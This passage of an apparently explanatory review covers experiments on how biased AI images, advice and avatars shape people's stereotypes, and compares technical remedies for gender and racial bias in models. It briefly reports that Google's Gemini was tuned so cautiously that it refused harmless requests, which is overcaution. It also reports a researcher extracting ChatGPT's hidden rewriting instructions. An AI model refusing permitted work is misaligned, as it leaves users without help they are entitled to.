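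Participants then took an implicit association test, in which they sorted words as fast as they could using two keys. In one part of the test, words for men shared a key with words such as "genius", and words for women shared the other key with words such as "friendly". In another part, the pairings were swapped. A positive score means that someone sorted faster when men and brilliance shared a key, and zero means no difference. The table gives the average scores.

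| What people saw first | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.18 | – |
| Objects and animals only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Four of four workers fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three of four fit the stereotype | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men per occupation | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Four of four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures didn't raise the score above the comparison group's. Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief look at such pictures adds little to an association people already have. The study could have missed a small effect, since the confidence interval for the fully stereotyped pictures includes increases of up to 0.16 standard deviations.

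Pictures that contradicted the stereotypes, showing women as physicists and men as nurses, halved the score in the first study. The later evidence is weaker. In the second study, people who saw these pictures scored significantly lower than people who saw no pictures, but not significantly lower than people who saw pictures of objects. In the third, they scored slightly higher than the comparison group.

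Sim and colleagues ran the third study in February 2025 and wonder whether heavy political news had made people less receptive. Chance is a simpler explanation. The three comparisons with the object groups show an average reduction of about 0.04, with a margin of error about as large, so it is still uncertain whether such pictures reduce implicit bias. In the first study, none of the pictures changed people's answers when the researchers asked directly whether brilliance is more common in men.

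Both sets of results could be right, because the studies measured different outcomes. Glickman and Sharot asked about the appearance of a financial manager, which their pictures showed directly. Sim and colleagues measured a general association between men and brilliance, which their pictures conveyed only indirectly. A person could come to expect financial managers to be White men without changing their view of men's intelligence.

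The studies also differed in the images people saw. Glickman and Sharot showed one occupation repeatedly, nearly always with the same kind of person. Sim and colleagues' stereotyped sets showed men in half of the occupations and women in the other half, and some of the jobs, such as receptionist, have little to do with brilliance.

The studies also used different baselines. Glickman and Sharot compared people's choices with their earlier ones, which makes small shifts easier to detect but may let participants guess the experiment's purpose. Sim and colleagues tested each person once and compared groups.

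In research on image search by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), which Sim and colleagues cite, people who saw stereotyped results favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped results. The stereotyped results may have increased bias, or the other results may have reduced it. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison group that sees no workers at all, which Sim and colleagues included.

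### Following an AI's suggestions

An AI system can also influence people while they are making a judgement. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 782 people. In the first two, participants looked at 24 photographs of young White women and men and picked two of six words to describe their first impression of each person's character. Two of the words were strongly associated with men, two with women and two with neither. Participants then judged 24 new faces with two of the words highlighted as an AI's recommendation, though the researchers had prepared the recommendations beforehand, without any analysis of the faces.

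Even without recommendations, people tended to choose masculine words for men and feminine words for women. Recommendations that followed this stereotype widened the gap, while those that contradicted it led people to choose more masculine words for women than for men.

In the other two experiments, people picked three words for each face, and GPT-3.5 wrote the recommendation, a short character description. The table shows how much of the recommendations' bias appeared in people's choices. A value of 1 would mean that the words people chose for men and women differed as much as the recommended ones, and in the same direction.

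| Experiment and form of recommendation | Follows the stereotype | Contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Highlighted words | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2. Highlighted words, new participants | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 3. Description using mostly the exact words | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 4. Description in GPT-3.5's own words | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Allan and colleagues conclude that advice that reinforces a stereotype spreads more easily than advice that challenges it. The gap was statistically significant only in the first two experiments, and part of it may come from how they calculated it. Their measure doesn't subtract the bias people had at the start, which raises the score for stereotypical advice and lowers the score for the other kind. If people's unaided choices leaned 0.08 towards the stereotype on this scale, and each kind of advice moved them 0.38 in its own direction, the scores would be 0.46 and 0.30.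 Those are almost exactly the results of the second experiment, but in this example the two kinds of advice are equally persuasive.

People were also less willing to accept feminine words than masculine ones when the AI recommended them for men, but not when it recommended them for women. The researchers suggest that decades of campaigning have challenged stereotypes about women more than those about men. Some people who accepted masculine words for a man would have chosen them anyway, which may also contribute to the difference.

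Neutral advice from GPT-3.5 closed the gap between men and women when its descriptions used mostly the exact neutral words. When the model could phrase the descriptions freely, people chose the neutral words less often and some of the gap remained. A developer who removes stereotypes from a system's advice therefore can't assume that users will follow the new advice as closely as the old.

Participants saw the recommendations while making their choices, and did not afterwards judge another set of faces without them. The experiments therefore show that people follow biased advice, but not that the advice changes their beliefs. Following advice is enough to do harm in some settings, for example if a recruiter reads an AI's description of a candidate while deciding whether to invite her for an interview.

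### Picking up a bias through practice

Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments distinguishes learning a bias from an AI from simply following its answers. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of the sets as sad. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and favouring the more common answer improved its predictions.

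New participants then did the task 300 times. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The share of "sad" answers among their initial answers, which they couldn't have copied from the network, rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last. It didn't rise significantly in another group, who saw answers from human participants.

The difference arose partly because the network's answers were more biased than people's, and partly because they were labelled as coming from an AI. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, the share of "sad" answers rose only to 55%. People also changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with a partner they correctly believed to be an AI, compared with 17% when they believed the same network was a person.

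People may not notice this influence. In a task about moving dots, one algorithm was always accurate and another consistently overestimated how many dots moved to the right. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the measured influence was the same. A company would therefore learn little by asking users whether its assistant has affected their opinions.

These tasks concern quick, ambiguous impressions, and few people have strong views about the average expression of 12 faces. Beliefs about women or ethnic groups form over many years and may be harder to shift in either direction. The experiments show one way a biased system could pass its bias to users, but they don't measure how much of a social stereotype people would learn.

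### Which pictures people pick and which they want

Image generators often offer several pictures at once, and the user decides which one to publish. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments on this choice, with 2,994 adults in the United States. People were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the available pictures were stereotyped.

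Some of this effect would occur even if users had no preference. Someone who picks at random from three pictures of men and one of a woman will choose a man 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues attribute people's choices to both the available options and their existing biases. Whatever the cause, a skewed selection leads to skewed advertisements and presentations, which other people then see.

People who knew that the pictures were stereotyped could correct their choices when they considered the stereotype harmful, but this awareness didn't reduce their use of stereotypes they considered harmless. The effect of a warning label would therefore depend on what each user considers harmful, while the effect of changing the selection of pictures would not.

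Users disagree about how image generators should show women and men at work. In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked people to choose a policy, and 44% wanted pictures that match the real workforce, while 32% wanted equal numbers. Another 18% said it didn't matter, 4% chose pictures that go against the existing imbalance, and 1% chose pictures that exaggerate it.

The researchers take the 4% as evidence that few people want pictures like those that reduced bias in their first study. But the policy people were asked about was to show more women than men in different professions if this helps to reduce inequality. The pictures in the experiment also showed men in jobs such as nursing, so people might have rated an accurate description of those pictures differently.

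Preferences also depended on what people had just seen. Women who had seen only objects mostly preferred pictures that match the workforce. Women who had seen equal numbers of women and men, or pictures that contradicted stereotypes, mostly preferred equal numbers. Men tended to prefer pictures that match the workforce, whatever they had seen. Developers can therefore use opinion surveys to learn what users expect now, but some of those expectations may change when the product changes.

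### How an avatar's appearance affects users

An AI system's appearance and manner can influence how people respond to it, even if its words stay the same. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) gave 215 people in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States a simulated interview for a customer support job. The interviewer was one of four lifelike HeyGen avatars: a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. It spent about three minutes asking four questions and responding to the answers. Each participant then saw a prerecorded video in which the same avatar rejected them.

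Before the rejection, people trusted the avatar about equally whether or not it shared their race or gender, with average ratings of 5.4 to 5.5 out of 7. Afterwards, they rated their agreement that their ethnicity had influenced the interviewer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.19 when the avatar's race differed from theirs and 1.82 when it matched. Most people in both groups therefore didn't suspect ethnic bias, but a mismatch made suspicion somewhat more common.

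On average, people rated the outcome as fairer when the avatar matched both their race and gender (2.92 out of 5) or neither (2.90) than when it matched only their race (2.62) or only their gender (2.64). Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues make people examine the interviewer more closely.

This pattern needs another test before an employer relies on it. The differences are small, and the results for suspected bias (p = 0.027) and fairness (p = 0.030) might not remain significant after a correction for the many measures the researchers tested. In an earlier experiment by Biswas and colleagues, which used prerecorded interviewers, the avatar's race and gender had no overall effect on perceived fairness. HeyGen supported the newer study, according to the Technical University of Munich's *How fair does AI seem in job interviews?*.

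If the result holds, an employer could treat every applicant identically and some would still feel discriminated against. Perceived fairness is also a poor way to detect actual bias. Participants in the experiment gave different fairness ratings even though they all received the same scripted rejection. Applicants who trust an avatar could also overlook a scoring system that treats them worse.

A humanlike manner can also make a chatbot more persuasive to some people. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,065 people. Humanlike chatbots strengthened conservative women's belief in the stereotype, apparently because the chatbots seemed more human and trustworthy. The finding concerns one group and one stereotype, so it may not hold for others.

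### The race people attribute to AI

In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*), Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) found that people in the United States, Japan and India tended to perceive AI systems as White even when the systems had no face, voice, name or body (reported in Dolan, 2026, *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*). This perception was associated with greater trust in the systems' recommendations.

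The association may come partly from how companies and film-makers depict AI. An earlier paper, *The Whiteness of AI*, argued that humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock pictures and films mostly present intelligent machines as White, in colour, ethnicity or both. Such portrayals could explain why people in Japan and India share the association, although the paper's argument rests on examples rather than an experiment.

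People sometimes rate Black avatars more favorably than White ones. In Lau and colleagues' experiment, people rated Black avatars slightly higher on one form of trust (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.28 for White avatars) and were more willing to be interviewed by AI again after seeing one. Gies College of Business (2023) describes a study in which people negotiated with sales chatbots and rated those with Black avatars as more competent and more human than those with White or Asian avatars.

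Gamez-Djokic and Waytz asked how people imagine a system they can't see, while the other studies measured reactions to particular faces. Lau and colleagues used only one avatar for each combination of race and gender, so the two Black avatars may simply have looked friendlier. Some participants may also have given Black avatars higher ratings to avoid appearing prejudiced.

Researchers disagree about whether people perceive robots as having a race, according to Scientific American. In a March 2026 study by He, Zhang and Barfield, more than 1,000 Americans matched robots of different colours with jobs, and their choices followed familiar biases. Participants only chose jobs for robots in pictures, so the study doesn't show how people would treat a robot they lived or worked with.

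### What happens over months of use

The exposures in these experiments were short. Glickman and Sharot showed each set of generated managers for 1.5 seconds. Participants spent about 15 minutes on the whole study by Sim and colleagues, including the tests, and about 20 minutes on the one by Allan and colleagues. Someone who uses an assistant every day receives far more output, but also has months of other experiences that may reinforce or contradict it.

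The task with sad and happy faces offers some indirect evidence on longer use. People's bias kept growing over 300 rounds, which suggests that repetition strengthens the effect. But the network gave answers throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have lasted once people worked alone. It might have faded, because the slight bias participants had before they saw the network's answers had disappeared with practice. Glickman and Sharot say that the question needs further research.

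Sim and colleagues found that the more often people used image generators, the more they agreed with sexist statements and with the idea that men are more brilliant than women. The correlations in their second study were weak, between 0.13 and 0.21, and don't show whether the use or the attitudes came first. Men scored higher on most of these measures in the first study, so if men also use image generators more, that alone could produce a correlation. The researchers repeated the implicit association test with some participants about ten weeks later, but they don't report the results in the main text.

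A direct test would randomly assign volunteers to use one of two versions of the same image generator for several months, one with its usual skew and one with balanced output. Researchers would measure the volunteers' beliefs and decisions before, during and some weeks after that period. A similar experiment with voice assistants could examine how people change when a system treats them differently from other users. For example, a teenage girl might come to see her own options differently if her assistant keeps suggesting nursing while her brother's suggests engineering. None of the experiments described in this section measured that kind of change.

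## Ways to reduce bias

Developers can reduce bias by changing the training data, the training process, the input to the finished model, or how the model produces its output. Remedies applied after training are usually cheaper, and some need no access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. None of the methods tested so far removes bias completely, and most of them reduce accuracy, slow the model down or remove useful information.

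### Changing the training data

If 80% of the people in a collection of pictures are men, the collection overrepresents men. A collection with equal numbers can still link gender with occupation, for example if every pilot is a man. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, call an imbalance in numbers representation bias and a link with occupation association bias:

Representation bias = |π − E[s]|

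Association bias = |E[y | s = 1] − E[y | s = 0]|

Here, s is 1 if a picture shows a member of the group and 0 if not, y is 1 if it shows the occupation and 0 if not, E is an average, and π is the share the group should have. If pilots make up 10% of the pictures of men and none of the pictures of women, the association bias is 0.10 even when there are as many women as men.

The researchers trained more than 150 CLIP-type models, each on a billion image-text pairs. Some models learned from the original data, and others from a version in which gender was balanced and uncorrelated with occupation, which meant dropping about 10% of the examples. The balanced data reduced both kinds of bias. Unlike the audit of LAION-400M, this experiment changed the data, so it shows that imbalanced data causes at least part of the gender bias in these models.

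The two biases responded differently to when balanced data was used in training. The researchers measured representation bias by checking whether a model favored "man" or "woman" as a label for 8,000 varied pictures, where it should usually favor neither. This bias depended mostly on the last data used in training, even if that was only the final tenth. Association bias changed gradually with the total amount of balanced data, whether it came early or late. A developer can therefore correct a general preference for men with a short extra round of training on balanced data, but needs much more of it to break the link between men and pilots.

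Removing the direct link between gender and occupation may not be enough, because a model can relearn it through other objects. If cockpits look like machines, and machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data, the model may still associate pilots with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to remove gender's links with many such objects too. This reduced representation bias but left more association bias than balancing only gender and occupation did, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

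Balancing tended to make the models better at classifying pictures but worse at matching them with captions. Better filtering and a newer design offset this harm. With both, the share of pictures for which the model found a correct caption among its top five rose from 86% to 87%. But Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing alone is not enough to make products built on such models behave fairly.

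Developers can also use counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding paired examples, such as a picture of a female mechanic to match one of a male mechanic. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that this reduced the gender gap by 6% on a test in which models match pronouns to people in pictures. A smaller set of examples, selected for how stereotypical they were, reduced the gap by 3% with about a third of the data. The bias was greater in the image encoder for CLIP and in the text encoder for PaliGemma 2, so developers need to find out which part of their model to retrain.

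Balancing the number of people from each group in the training data reduces bias less when the groups behave differently in the recordings. For example, if a dataset has equal numbers of women and men talking on camera but the women smile more, an avatar trained on it will still move differently for women and men.

### Removing identity from a model's internal vectors

Delbosc and colleagues tried to solve this problem for FaceGen, the model that generates an avatar's facial movements from speech. They call the result FairGenderGen and trained it as follows:

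1. They started with the trained FaceGen. Its encoder turns four seconds of speech into internal vectors, and its decoders turn those vectors into movements of the head, eyes and face.
2. They attached a small classifier that tries to guess the speaker's gender from the internal vectors. It skips segments in which nobody speaks.
3. For each batch of recordings, the software computed two errors: L_y, which is high when the movements are unrealistic, and L_gender, which is high when the classifier guesses badly.
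4. It adjusted the classifier to make L_gender smaller.
5. It adjusted the encoder to make L_y smaller and L_gender larger.
6. After training, they discarded the classifier, so generating movements takes no longer than before.

The fifth step relies on a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier. Training works by computing a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the error. The layer multiplies the classifier's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder, where λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. In simplified form, the encoder's weights θ change like this:

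θ ← θ − η(∂L_y/∂θ − 0.1 λ ∂L_gender/∂θ)

Here η sets the size of each step, and 0.1 is the importance the researchers gave to hiding gender.

Suppose one number in the internal vectors is usually about 2 for women and 1 for men, so the classifier learns to rely on it. Without the reversal, training would widen the gap between 2 and 1 because that makes gender easier to predict, but the reversal makes training narrow the gap instead. The classifier then has to use another clue, which the encoder learns to weaken too, as long as the movements don't get too much worse.

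A separate classifier, trained on real recordings, correctly identified the speaker's gender in 81% of FaceGen's segments but only 49% of FairGenderGen's. It labelled 66% of the woman's FairGenderGen segments and 65% of the man's as female, so its labels no longer depended on who was speaking. A new classifier trained on FairGenderGen's output might still detect traces of gender that this one missed. The measured distance between the woman's and the man's movements fell from 32.4 to 24.7, though some distance would remain between any two people saying different things.

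Thirty people in France then rated short clips of the avatars from 0 to 100. They rated FairGenderGen's movements as a better match for the speech than FaceGen's (54 compared with 43). Believability rose from 43 to 54 for the male avatar but fell from 50 to 45 for the female one. The fall was not statistically significant, but FairGenderGen's male avatar was rated significantly more believable than its female avatar, a gap that was absent with FaceGen.

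Delbosc and colleagues suggest that viewers expect more expressive behaviour from women and rate a female avatar lower when it is missing. Another possible reason is that the male avatar gained livelier movements, since their classifier labelled most of the new movements female. With one man, one woman and four clips, the study can't show which explanation is right. It does show that a developer who removes a difference from the output also has to check how people react.

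### Applying the same method to audio language models

Al Ali and colleagues applied gradient reversal to three audio language models. They used 4,000 gender-balanced recordings to change only the part of each model that encodes sound. To preserve the models' other abilities, they also trained them on ordinary audio tasks, after removing tasks that mentioned gender.

They then tried a milder remedy called distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's word probabilities. They trained the new model to imitate the gender-blind version on questions that invite stereotypes, such as what a speaker is doing in a kindergarten, and the original model on everything else. They wanted a model that could recognise gender when asked but would otherwise ignore it. The table gives the log odds ratios for stereotypical word choices, where 0 means no association, and accuracy on a general test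 of audio understanding.

| Model | Version | Names gender correctly | Log odds ratio | General audio test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Original | 81.5% | 0.40 | 42.1% |
| | Gender removed | 46.0% | 0.10 | 46.6% |
| | Distilled | 70.4% | 0.23 | – |
| Qwen3-Omni | Original | 99.9% | 0.24 | 75.0% |
| | Gender removed | 54.5% | 0.10 | 71.3% |
| | Distilled | 99.9% | 0.22 | – |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | Original | 96.4% | 0.25 | 75.3% |
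| | Gender removed | 50.8% | 0.18 | 73.5% |
| | Distilled | 93.4% | 0.21 | – |

Removing gender information reduced the bias in all three models. Distillation reduced it in Qwen2-Audio but made little difference in the two newer models. The loss in general ability may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because the researchers tried 48 settings per model and, among the versions that could no longer name gender reliably, picked the one that did best on this same test.

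The models also failed to name gender in different ways, which the accuracy figures don't show. Qwen3-Omni called 95.5% of the speakers female. Nemotron declined to answer 37% of the time but was right 81% of the time when it did answer, so much of the information about gender remained. When asked to describe a speaker, it still used the correct pronoun 72% of the time.

Reducing a model's bias can also make it treat everyone worse in some other way. After the change, Nemotron chose the stereotypically feminine word for 58% of men and 62% of women, up from 48% and 54%. The gap shrank from six percentage points to four, but both groups got the feminine word more often. Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron also used the wrong pronoun more often, which would matter in a product that talks about its users in the third person.

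### Altering or transcribing the voice

A company that can't retrain a model can change its input instead. Holtermann and colleagues tested this by sorting their recordings into eight groups by pitch and lowering the highest group, with a median pitch of 219 hertz, in steps towards the lowest group's 99 hertz. As the pitch fell, the models chose fewer feminine adjectives. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them for 61% of the unaltered high voices and 47% of the unaltered low ones. Lowering the pitch of the high voices reduced their share to 47% as well.

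The researchers report that no significant difference remained between the lowered voices and the naturally low ones in any of the eight models. That result is partly due to their method, because for each model they selected the step at which the two groups were closest. The steady change from step to step is better evidence that pitch itself affects word choice.

The software that alters pitch can itself change a model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose feminine adjectives for 25% of the original low-voice recordings, but for 34% of the same recordings after the software processed them with a negligible change in pitch. This increase is slightly larger than the 8-point difference between unaltered high and low voices. A company that uses such software to make a model's answers equal across voices could therefore shift the answers for everyone.

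Holtermann and colleagues didn't test how changing the pitch affects the models' other abilities, but Al Ali and colleagues did. When they gave every recording the same median pitch, 144 hertz, accuracy on the general audio test fell by 4 to 6 points in all three models. Qwen3-Omni still named the speaker's gender correctly 66% of the time, because resonance and intonation also reveal gender. Changing the pitch doesn't hide an accent either.

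The model also no longer receives the user's own voice. An AI singing teacher or language tutor couldn't do its job with altered pitch, and an assistant that tells household members apart by voice might mix them up.

Transcribing speech before passing it to the model removes pitch, resonance and most of the accent, and any company can do it with an ordinary speech recogniser. In tests by Wei and colleagues, this made answers to exam questions more consistent across voices. But the model can no longer detect from the voice that a caller is frightened or sarcastic, and the extra step can delay the reply.

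Transcripts also still contain names, dialect words and the recogniser's unequal errors. A typed name affected GPT-4o Audio's choice of professions more than a voice did, so transcription could increase its bias if users give their names.

Choosing the input by task would be a sensible compromise. An AI interviewer that scores the content of an answer needs only a checked transcript, while a crisis line needs the sound. Asking everyone to type would hide the voice completely but exclude people who have trouble reading or using a keyboard. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Holtermann and colleagues, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them. About 44% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity to shape its replies, so hiding those traits may also attract users.

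### Combining several versions of the same face

Software can also reduce bias while the model chooses each word. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model effectively answers twice about the same picture, once as if it showed a woman and once as if it showed a man, and the software combines the two answers.

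The preparation takes place once. The researchers passed 1,000 pictures of people from each group through the model and trained a simple classifier at each layer of its image-processing part. Each classifier supplies a direction d, along which the vectors for women and men differ most clearly. When a user sends a picture, the software shifts its vectors h away from the group the person appears to belong to:

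h′ = h − α P σ d

P is the classifier's estimate of the group, σ is the usual spread of values at that layer, and α sets the strength of the shift. For race, the software makes one shifted version for each of the other groups.

The language model then processes the original and the shifted vectors side by side. For each new word, the software compares their predictions at several middle and late layers and picks the layer where they differ most. It combines the scores z and z′ that the two versions give to every possible word there:

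p = softmax(w z + w′ z′)

The weights w and w′ add up to one and depend on how certain each version is about a word. Suppose the original scores "nurse" one point higher than "doctor", which gives "nurse" a probability of 73% if these are the only options, and the shifted version does the reverse. With equal weights, each word ends up at 50%. The software also excludes any word to which the original version gave a very low probability, so the mixture can't produce nonsense.

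With the paper's settings, neither version ever gets more than 59% of the weight for any word, so the result is close to a plain average. The choice of layer matters more. In one model, combining the predictions at the last layer left a bias of 11.1, compared with 7.9 at the layer with the most disagreement.

Xiao and colleagues compared the method with four others on pictures of people at work, edited to change only the person's gender. The models chose one occupation from a pair, such as lawyer and legal secretary, and there were ten pairs. In the table, bias is the average change, in percentage points, in an answer's probability when the gender changes, and accuracy is the percentage of correct choices.

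| Remedy | LLaVA-1.5, bias | Accuracy | Qwen3-VL, bias | Accuracy | InternVL2, bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 68.5 | 15.7 | 77.7 | 16.2 | 76.1 |
| Ask the model to remove bias from its first answer | 24.4 | 68.6 | 13.8 | 76.8 | 18.9 | 75.7 |
| Ask it to explain possible bias before answering | 13.6 | 62.1 | 7.4 | 69.9 | 14.2 | 75.7 |
| Delete the gender direction from the picture's vectors | 22.4 | 68.7 | 15.5 | 76.7 | 16.0 | 75.9 |
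| Compare with a deliberately biased answer | 23.3 | 69.1 | 14.8 | 74.4 | 13.6 | 75.2 |
| Counterfactual ensemble decoding | 7.9 | 68.9 | 4.1 | 76.0 | 9.1 | 78.8 |

Ensemble decoding cut the bias by 61% on average with little change in accuracy, and it reduced racial bias by 48% in another test. It is slower, taking 7.8 seconds to write 128 tokens compared with 5.5 seconds for the unmodified model. It also requires full access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use it.

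The strength α also has to be chosen carefully, because too strong a shift brought some of the bias back. The researchers tuned it on a tenth of each test before using the rest, but a company whose users ask about anything has no such test. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gave "legal secretary" a probability of 94% for a picture of a legal secretary and 77% for the version with the other gender. With ensemble decoding, the figures were 76% and 82%. The gap shrank but changed direction, and the model became less sure of the right answer for the original picture.

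A lower bias score on the racial test doesn't always mean a better answer. When the test asked which face belonged to a "terrorist", LLaVA-1.5 picked Black people 39% of the time and White people 12%. Ensemble decoding changed these figures to 29% and 25%. The choices are more equal, but the model should not pick anyone. This averaging also does harm where appearance is relevant, as in make-up advice.

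### Telling the model to ignore identity

Written instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, and anyone can add them, but the evidence that they work is weak. Hirota and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B not to judge people by race, gender, age or other physical characteristics, and then asked for stories as before. The gender score fell only from 27.3 to 25.2. They tested only one model with one wording, and a newer model might follow such an instruction better.

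In the table above, asking a model to remove bias from its answer increased the bias in two of the three models. Asking it to explain possible bias before answering was more effective, but lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL by 6 to 8 points. An instruction adds words to the prompt but leaves the face in it, so the model still uses the vectors that encode the person's gender in every calculation. Instructions against bias can also make a model overlook differences that matter, as Wang and colleagues found with text.

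### Why declining to name gender isn't enough

Some developers train a model to decline when a user asks what gender a person is. GPT-4o Audio declined consistently in tests by Holtermann and colleagues, but its word choices still varied with pitch. It chose feminine adjectives for 47% of the highest-pitched recordings and 39% of the lowest-pitched ones, and feminine professions for 52% and 45% respectively. When the researchers compared men and women with matched words, the association with stereotypes was weak but present.

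Training a model to decline one kind of question changes its answers to those questions but doesn't delete the relevant information from its vectors. The model can become more likely to say "I can't tell" when asked "Is the speaker a man or a woman?" while the same vectors continue to shift the probabilities of "baking" and "hiking" when it is asked for hobbies.

Vision-language models can also refuse more direct questions about people without being less biased in other tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more of these questions than GPT-5 on every benchmark that Hirota and colleagues checked, but its stories varied more with the user's apparent gender. Only a paired test on the tasks people use these models for can show whether gender affects the results.

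Declining can still prevent a separate harm, since a model that doesn't guess a person's gender can't announce a wrong guess.

### Adding variety to generated pictures

An image generator has to give each person it depicts some appearance, so it can't ignore identity. In systems where a language model rewrites users' descriptions, one remedy is to instruct that model to vary the people in them. It may change "a doctor" to "a South Asian woman working as a doctor" for one request and "a Black man working as a doctor" for the next.

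*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article critical of such changes, traces the practice at OpenAI. In July 2022 the company announced that DALL-E 2 would show people who reflect the diversity of the world's population when a description didn't specify race or gender. In December 2023 a researcher extracted instructions that directed ChatGPT to state each person's gender and ancestry and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". Instructions extracted a month later no longer included the rule.

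Giving each ancestry equal probability works poorly for groups of people. If a prompt rewriter chooses independently among five ancestries for each person, all four members of a family will share an ancestry less than 1% of the time. In January 2024, a developer complained that a request for a girl called Kate making pizza with friends had come back with five ancestries assigned to the children.

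Tuning a model to generate more diverse images of people can make those images inaccurate. In February 2024, users posted pictures in which Google's Gemini had drawn German soldiers of the 1940s as Black and Asian people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and called the pictures "embarrassing and wrong". According to Popular AI, the company explained on 23 February that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range was inappropriate. Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

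A system that adds demographic variety has to recognise whether a description leaves race open, as "a doctor" does, or largely settles it, as a description of a particular army does. It must also follow what the user specified. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in March 2025, when it wrote that its demographic choices might not match particular cultures or places and that the system should follow users' explicit preferences. It said it aimed to represent a broader range of people than the most common groups.

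In 2026 OpenAI's API still rewrites descriptions automatically, but it returns the rewritten text, so a customer can check what the rewriter added. The customer can't tell from this text whether OpenAI still tells the rewriter to vary the people in images. If OpenAI does, the instruction has little effect on plain descriptions, since nearly all the people GPT Image 1.5 drew in Balestri's audit looked White.

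Rewriting prompts can also make a generator harder to control. In an experiment with 1,891 people who tried to reproduce a target picture, automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. That figure covers all changes to the prompts, not only those involving race and gender.

### Letting users set the mix

AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that lets the user set what share of the people in its pictures belongs to each group, such as 70% women. They had SDXL generate pictures of 21 professions for each of 12 combinations of race and gender, such as Indian women, and then used each set of pictures to train a small adjustment to SDXL's weights. For every new picture, the software picks one of the 12 adjustments at random, with probabilities that match the user's chosen mix.

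With an equal mix, the system, called SDXL-Inc, drew nearly equal numbers of women and men. Across eight professions and eight other descriptions, such as "intelligent" and "poor", the standard deviation of the gender shares fell from 40.3 to 2.7. The racial shares also became much more even, including for descriptions the researchers hadn't used in training. The researchers also obtained large reductions with GPT-4 as part of the system.

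The method needs access to the generator's weights and a separate adjustment for every combination of groups. It covers only two genders and six races. The random choice suits a request for "a pilot", but software would have to switch it off when the description names a person or a period, to avoid repeating Gemini's mistake.

Equal numbers in SDXL-Inc also don't make the members of a group look less alike, because the model learned from SDXL's own pictures. The improvement for Middle Eastern faces came from a separate version, SDXL-Div, which AlDahoul and colleagues trained on varied photographs from Flickr. SDXL-Div also reduced the similarity among Latino faces from 0.54 to 0.39.

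The researchers also tested whether the varied pictures affect viewers. Participants saw six pictures or none and then estimated, for example, what percentage of US chefs are White or what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Those who saw varied pictures gave lower estimates than those who saw none, and in three of four experiments those who saw SDXL's uniform pictures gave higher ones. Telling participants that an AI had made the pictures had no significant effect. The researchers treat a lower estimate as less biased, but it isn't necessarily closer to the truth, and participants gave their estimates immediately after seeing the pictures.

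### Comparing the remedies

The choice of remedy depends first on what a company controls. A company that rents a model can transcribe speech or rewrite prompts, but only someone with the weights can use gradient reversal or ensemble decoding. The studies used different models and tests, so comparing their results doesn't show which remedies work better. None shows whether the gains add up when a developer combines several remedies.

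| Remedy | Stage | Access needed | Evidence | Main cost or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the data | Before training | Training data and the means to retrain | Causal, from over 150 CLIP-type models | Links with occupations fade slowly; can harm matching of pictures with captions |
| Adding paired examples | Before or during training | Training data and weights | 6% smaller gender gap in one study | Requires many matched examples |
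| Gradient reversal | Training | Weights | Less bias in three audio models; one small study of avatars | Wrong pronouns; some identity information remains |
| Distillation | Training | Weights | Clear gain in one of three audio models | Little effect on the newer two |
| Altering pitch | Input | Control of the recording | Word choice shifted in eight models | 4 to 6 points of audio understanding; the user's own voice |
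| Transcribing first | Input | Control of the recording | More consistent exam answers | Loses emotion and tone; unequal recognition errors |
| Ensemble decoding | Answer | Weights | 61% less gender bias in three models | 42% more time; can overcorrect |
| Instructions | Answer | None | Small or inconsistent effects | Can lower accuracy |
| Rewriting descriptions | Image generation | Control of the prompt | Variety depends on the instruction | Wrong people in specific settings, as with Gemini |
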